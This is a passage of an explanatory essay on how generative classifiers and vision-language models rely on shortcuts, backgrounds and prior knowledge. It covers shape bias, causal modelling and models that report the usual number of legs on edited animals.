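The Waterbirds result is the most striking, but training from scratch on only 4,795 pictures puts ordinary networks at a big disadvantage. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, which was first trained on ImageNet, scored 60% or more in its worst group with plain training and 91.4% with group-robust training, which used background labels. The generative classifier also had outside help from a ready-made network that compressed the pictures. When the researchers replaced this network with a simple compression fitted to each data set, the worst-group score on Waterbirds fell to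 61.7%, though the score at Camelyon17's new hospital rose to 93.8%. They conclude that the ready-made network made no consistent difference, which is fair across the data sets, but it accounted for nearly 18 points on Waterbirds.

It's also unclear whether the generative classifier treated the background differently. On Waterbirds and FMoW, its worst-group accuracy was about what you'd expect from an ordinary classifier with the same average accuracy, so it may just have learned more about birds from few pictures. On CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps Camelyon17, it did better in the worst case than ordinary classifiers with the same average, which is stronger evidence of a different strategy. Size doesn't seem to explain the gap. The image generator had 395 million weights and the smallest ResNet had 26 million, but larger ResNets didn't close the gap, and the three-way comparison on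 CivilComments used models of equal size.

Results on ImageNet were also mixed. The 79.1% classifier scored 30.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of especially hard photographs, while the best ordinary network in the comparison scored 20.8%. On ObjectNet, another test with unfamiliar pictures, that network did better, scoring 39.9% to the classifier's 33.9%. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues note that ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, which gives an advantage to a classifier that makes different mistakes from a ResNet-50.

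### Consistent cues and loud ones

To understand the advantage, Li, Kumar and Pathak built a much simpler task. Each example has one reliable feature, which scatters around +1 for one label and −1 for the other with a standard deviation of 0.15. A shortcut feature is either +B or −B, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. Another 1,024 features are noise. The discriminative method was logistic regression, a classifier that consists of only the final weighted sum. The generative method was linear discriminant analysis, which models the examples of each label as a bell-shaped cloud.

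For features that vary independently within each label, the generative method's weights follow a short formula:

weight = difference between the feature's two averages / its variance within a label

With unlimited data, the reliable feature gets a weight of 2 / 0.15², or about 89. The shortcut averages 0.8B for one label and −0.8B for the other, with a variance of 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B / 0.36B², or 4.4/B. Multiplying this weight by the shortcut's value, B, gives a contribution of 4.4 to the score, however large B is. A cue's contribution under this generative method therefore depends on its consistency, not its strength. In the two-weight model, a background three times as strong as the bird contributed nine times as much.

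In the experiment, it put almost no weight on the shortcut after seeing only 16 examples. Logistic regression needed thousands.

The generative method loses its advantage when the reliable feature is less consistent. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the feature's weight falls to 5.6, close to the shortcut's 4.4. When the shortcut points the wrong way, the classifier is wrong whenever the reliable feature falls below 0.8, compared with its usual 1, which happens about 37% of the time. Here the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. Logistic regression also does better when the noise features are weak, because it has little to overfit. In between, logistic regression can do better on familiar data but worse when the shortcut fails, roughly as happened on CelebA and CivilComments.

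By the same formula, if the sea were a shortcut that agreed with the dolphin label 99.9% of the time, it would contribute about 500, far more than the reliable feature's 89. A preference for consistent cues helps only if the animal varies less than its surroundings, and in dolphin photographs the sea hardly varies, while the visible part of the dolphin varies a great deal.

### Shape bias near the human level

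Jaini and colleagues turned three text-to-image models into classifiers and tested them on pictures such as the cat with elephant skin. Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, compared with an average of 96% for people. A standard ResNet-50 had 21%, and the previous record holder, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, had 87%. Imagen's mistakes also matched people's more closely than any other model's did, though people's mistakes matched one another's much more closely.

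Much of this may come from the noise. Random noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines, so a network that works with noisy pictures has to rely more on shape. Jaini and colleagues tested this by training and testing an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures with the same kind of noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, even though it doesn't model how pictures arise. Its accuracy on a range of altered pictures fell from 56% to 43%. The pictures given to Imagen were also shrunk to 64 pixels on a side, which probably removed more texture.

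Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Parti doesn't use it. Parti builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, and still reached a shape-bias score of 92%. Given the limits of that score, the models' trouble with rotation is more telling. All three were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated pictures, and they also struggled to draw an upside-down dog on request. A model that represented a dog as a solid body should find both tasks fairly easy.

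### Better generators, and the background again

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion as classifiers on 33 tasks about objects and their properties, positions and number. The models often beat CLIP at spatial relations but were weak at counting. The newest version generates complex scenes best, but it scored 39%, while the earlier ones scored 43%. We would expect the opposite if learning to generate images taught a model to understand them.

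Each version did well on its own generated pictures and worse on those from other versions, with the largest drop for the newest. Adjusting how much each noise level counted, using 5% of the test data, recovered much of the loss on real pictures. So the models had some knowledge that the standard scoring did not reveal. The same may be true of FLUX.1-dev, another image generator, which *BiGain* found to be only slightly better than guessing when used this way.

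*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that these classifiers use shortcuts. It compares Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that uses the same text network, on 20 ImageNet categories with altered backgrounds.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
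| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Fathi and colleagues blame the scoring rule, which adds up errors over the whole picture. Suppose a dolphin on a lawn takes up 1,000 of a picture's numbers and the grass 9,000. If the caption "dolphin" lowers the error by 0.01 for each number on the body, it lowers the total by 10. If "cow" lowers the error by only 0.002 for each number on the grass, it lowers the total by 18, so the classifier picks "cow". Having to account for the whole picture is supposed to protect the classifier from shortcuts, but here it gives the largest region the most influence.

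Their heatmaps show most of the error in the background, but they are weaker evidence than the table because an error that is the same for every label cancels out when labels are compared. The comparison with OpenCLIP isn't perfectly matched, since the two models learned from different pictures. It therefore doesn't contradict the Waterbirds result, where both kinds of classifier had the same training pictures, but it does show that a generative classifier can depend heavily on backgrounds. However, Stable Diffusion was less likely than OpenCLIP to attach one object's colour or shape to another object in the same picture.

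### From modelling pictures to modelling causes

A generator trained on photographs can match P(picture | dolphin) perfectly without separating the dolphin's body from how people tend to photograph dolphins. The denoising loss does not reward a model for leaving out a causal link from the dolphin to the sea.

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) tests how much this matters, using handwritten digits whose properties affect one another in known ways. The experimenters changed one property and checked what else changed in the generated picture. A generator that modeled only which properties go together sometimes changed the digit itself, although none of the other properties causes the digit. This is like replacing the sea behind a dolphin with a lawn and getting a cow. Another generator held everything else fixed, which was right only when the changed property was an effect. The generator given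 the causal graph did well in every setting.

Drawing mistakes suggest another kind of gap in what image generators have learned. For a long time they drew horses with extra legs, and according to *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026), models without special tuning still produce hands with extra or missing fingers. Each leg or finger looks right by itself, so the models have evidently learned individual parts better than the overall body plan. They also have trouble departing from that plan when asked. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) requested pictures of animals with a changed number of legs and had to reject many of the results, though some of the rejects were merely unclear or badly drawn.

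A model that draws badly can still classify well. It only needs to give the picture a higher probability under the right label than under the wrong ones, even if its estimates of those probabilities are poor. Li, Kumar and Pathak's CelebA model already classified hair colour with 90% accuracy when its portraits still had obvious flaws. By the same reasoning, a flawless drawing of a dolphin is weak evidence that a model would recognise one on a lawn.

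Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tried to test image generators' causal knowledge directly. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every time the farmer appears, until it is killed for Thanksgiving. They wrote 1,092 scenarios in three versions. The first follows the laws of nature, the second changes a law and describes the result, and the third changes the law without describing the result, so the generator has to infer it. Google's Nano Banana Pro, the best of 14 generators, scored 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67 on the three versions, with Gemini 3 Pro as judge. FLUX.2-dev, one of the best open models, scored 0.83, 0.48 and 0.29.

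Some of that decline comes from the scoring, which sets the second and third scores to zero for any scenario where the first is below 0.5, and so lowers the weaker models' scores more. In a simpler test with abstract symbols, several generators did almost as badly with real laws as with altered ones. FLUX.2-dev, for example, scored 0.53 on real laws and 0.52 on altered ones. These generators struggled to follow any rules in that test, so habit can't be the only problem. Nano Banana Pro's 0.67 on the hardest version is hard to explain if it can only reproduce familiar scenes, although the skill may lie in how it processes the text.

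The best evidence for generation concerns geometry. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave Nano Banana Pro a little extra training in drawing its answers to visual tasks, such as colouring each pixel by its distance from the camera. On data sets new to all the compared models, it judged distance slightly better than the leading specialist model, scoring 0.929 against 0.918 on a standard accuracy measure. Its estimates of which way surfaces face were off by an average of 18.9 degrees, compared with 19.6 for the best specialist. It also outlined objects in street scenes better than other general-purpose models, though a model trained on those scenes did much better.

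The distance and tilt of surfaces help determine how a picture looks, so a model that recovers them does more than count patches. Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the generator already had this knowledge and that the extra training only made it usable. That is likely, given how little extra training there was, but they didn't give the same training to an equally large model of another kind. These tasks also don't show that the model uses geometry when it names an animal. One way to find out would be to show it a dolphin at an unusual angle and check whether it gets both the surfaces and the name right.

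## Current multimodal models shown altered animals

An ordinary classifier can only name what is in a picture, but a chatbot that accepts pictures can also answer questions about it, such as how many fins a dolphin has. These vision-language models usually combine a picture encoder, often a version of CLIP, with a language model. The encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. The language model has also been trained on many statements that dogs have four legs. A model that counts the legs in an ordinary photograph of a dog therefore gives the same answer as one that recognises the dog and recalls the usual number. A picture of a dog with five legs can distinguish the two, because counting gives five and recall gives four.

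### Adding a fifth leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. After removing the poor pictures, they had 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They showed each picture at three sizes to five leading models of the time and asked how many legs the animal had, without naming the species. All five models had correctly answered every question about a sample of unedited pictures, which also included logos, flags and game boards.

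The table shows the results for the edited animals, along with those of people who saw each picture for two seconds.

| | Right number | Usual number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 79.7% |
| o3 | 0.9% | 93.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 97.3% |
| People | 93.8% | 5.0% |

On average, the models were right 2.1% of the time and gave the usual number 94.1% of the time. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later, was right 4.8% of the time. The models also failed when shown the original and edited animals side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs. They reported a difference in only 11.8% of pairs, while random guessing would have given 50%.

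A puma with five legs is still a puma, and a classifier that had learned the body plan should still call it one. Miscounting its legs is a different mistake from misidentifying the animal. The answer "four" is correct for pumas in general, but these models failed to work out which parts this particular puma has. A model at the top of the scale from surface features to principles would explain the picture by the body that produced it, so it would have noticed the extra leg.

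Relying somewhat on the usual number is sensible, since an extra leg in a real photograph probably belongs to a second animal. People also rely on it when rushed. Those who saw the edited animals for only a fifth of a second, a limit the models did not have, were right 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time.

### Scores for models released in 2026

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, all released in 2026. It used 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and one in which an image generator had changed the number of some part. The altered pictures include a giraffe with five heads, a gecko with one leg and a car with six wheels. The models chose from four numbers, so guessing would score 25%.

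| | Ordinary pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of the 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 (62.1%), scored highest on the edited pictures. The human scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, so a single person would probably score somewhat lower.

When the models were wrong on an edited picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Random errors would have produced it about 33% of the time, since it was one of three wrong options. The models had more trouble with missing parts than added ones, giving the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

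The two tests are too different for the rise from 2% to about half right to measure a year's progress. A giraffe with five heads is easier to notice than a dog with one extra leg, and many of the newer pictures show buildings, food or flags. The models were right about 82% of edited houses but only 20% of edited insects and other crawling creatures. The question format matters less, because the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

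These scores are for models answering without step-by-step reasoning, and the strongest models of late 2026 may score higher. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* advertises industry-leading scores on Vo and colleagues' test. Now that companies compete on this test, a high score could come partly from training on similar pictures.

### Longer reasoning, zooming in and pointing

Vo and colleagues found that the accuracy of reasoning models rose with the length of their reasoning, to about 40% on a subset of the questions, and then fell. They attribute the fall to overthinking, but they didn't set the length of the reasoning, so the models may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them. Alzahrani and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by turning it on and off in four open models. Turning it on raised accuracy on edited pictures by 3.8 points on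 average.

Tools for cropping and enlarging the picture helped about as little. They raised o4-mini's average score across all of Vo and colleagues' subjects from 23.2% to 25.1%, and its score on animals from 0% to 3.3%. Vo and colleagues attribute the small gain to overconfidence, because the model used the tools on only 30% of the questions. That may be right for logos and flags, where o4-mini did much better when it used the tools. Overconfidence can't be the main reason for the small gain on animals, since o4-mini counted only 8.3% of them correctly even when it used the tools.

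In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave the models ready-made close-ups of the relevant part, so the models didn't have to choose where to look. Across five kinds of edited picture, the better type of close-up raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8, but it helped hardly any of the six open models. On counting, even the most helpful view lowered the average across all the models by 3.1 points. The test was harsh because the researchers deliberately worded the questions to remind the models of the usual answer.

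Models that can point to each leg did much better. Moondream, a model with only 2 billion weights, can return a list of positions, one for each leg it finds. Vo and colleagues took the length of the list as its answer, which was right for 74.4% of the edited animals. Molmo, a larger model, was not told whether to point and did so only some of the time. It was right 48.9% of the time overall and 90.1% of the time when it pointed. So the extra legs are clear enough for a small model to find, at least if it has to mark each one. Telling ordinary models to locate each leg and then count raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

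### Shape or texture, depending on the question

Wording did little for counting, but *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that it did affect how models used the conflict pictures, such as the cat with elephant skin. The paper tested vision-language models from 2023 and 2024. When asked neutrally which of 16 labels fitted best, most of the models had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, compared with 22% for a standard ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

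The researchers then changed only the question, for example by asking the model to identify the main shape or the main texture. They also had a language model search for wordings that pushed the answers further towards shape or texture. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the wording. The share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed, so the model had not simply become worse at recognising one of them.

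This is hard to reconcile with a single fixed rule for turning a picture into a label. The weights and pictures were the same each time, and in most of these models the encoder never receives the question, so its output was the same too. That output must therefore contain information about both the cat's contours and the elephant's skin, and the language model must select between them. Like any program, the model does follow a fixed rule if the question counts as an input, but then "this model goes by texture" is incomplete without the question. Descriptions of an ordinary classifier don't need this qualification, because its last step always uses the same weights.

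Steering left most answers unchanged. The wordings were also tried and scored on the same pictures, so the range shows what is possible more than what is typical. People are also hard to steer. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape, their shape bias fell only to about 70%.

Gavrikov and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that three of the models gave to each label, and found that nearly all the probability went to one cue. In LLaVA-NeXT, the shape and texture labels were the two most probable for only 17.7% of pictures. A cue can therefore be present in the encoder's output but have almost no effect on the answer, which is one way a model could fail to report an animal's fifth leg.

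### Why the count comes out wrong

A wrong count has at least three possible explanations. The encoder may have lost the information about the extra leg, so later parts of the model couldn't count it. The language model may have received that information but answered four because dogs normally have four legs. Or the model may have interpreted "How many legs does this animal have?" as a question about the species. Researchers can separate these explanations by combining two tests. They can train a simple classifier on the encoder's output to distinguish four legs from five, and they can instruct the model to count only the legs visible in the image.

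| Explanation | Simple classifier on the encoder's output | Model told to count what it sees |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder lost the leg | Close to guessing | Still wrong |
| Prior knowledge overrode the leg | Accurate | Still mostly wrong |
| The model misread the question | Accurate | Mostly right |

Misreading the question seems to explain little of the models' error. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some pictures had been altered and told them to count only what was visible, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 percentage points, to 53.8%. A similar instruction in Vo and colleagues' test raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

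Vo and colleagues tried the simple classifier on LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. Its encoder is SigLIP, the network that did well on the anagrams. They made 6,594 new pictures of mammals with four or five legs and used 696 of them for the test.

| | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on the encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Simple classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
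| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a simple classifier could still tell most of them apart using the language model's last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. The result fits that explanation well, but there are two reasons for caution.

The simple classifier may have detected the editing instead of the leg. The five-legged animals had been edited an extra time, which can leave faint traces, and the four-legged ones presumably had not. A fairer comparison would have the generator redraw one of the normal legs on the four-legged animals. The multimodal model was right only 65.5% of the time on the rectangles, where prior knowledge gives it no reason to expect four rather than five, so it is also bad at counting.

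Other experiments on open models support the idea that prior knowledge plays a part. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points when Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognise. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture was enough to trigger the usual number. Making the language model give more weight to the patches that showed those parts raised accuracy by 3.3 points without adding any information, so the models had not been using everything they received. But the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model, which exaggerates that gain, and these improvements are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people.

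For o4-mini, the evidence points the other way. Vo and colleagues showed it one normal and one five-legged animal, correctly labelled, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the usual number only 13.0% of the time, down from 97.3%, but it was right only 8.3% of the time. Nearly four answers in five were neither the usual number nor the right one. If prior knowledge had been the only obstacle, taking it away should have produced correct counts. (GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% with the same help, but it could have scored 75% by always answering "five".)

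So besides being biased toward the usual number of legs, o4-mini probably lacked a usable count of the legs in the image. It's unclear whether its encoder lost information about the leg or its language model couldn't count what the encoder passed on. Testing this requires training a classifier on the model's internal activations, which only OpenAI can do. Outsiders can't run that test on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna either, but anyone who downloads the weights of Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8 can run it on those models.
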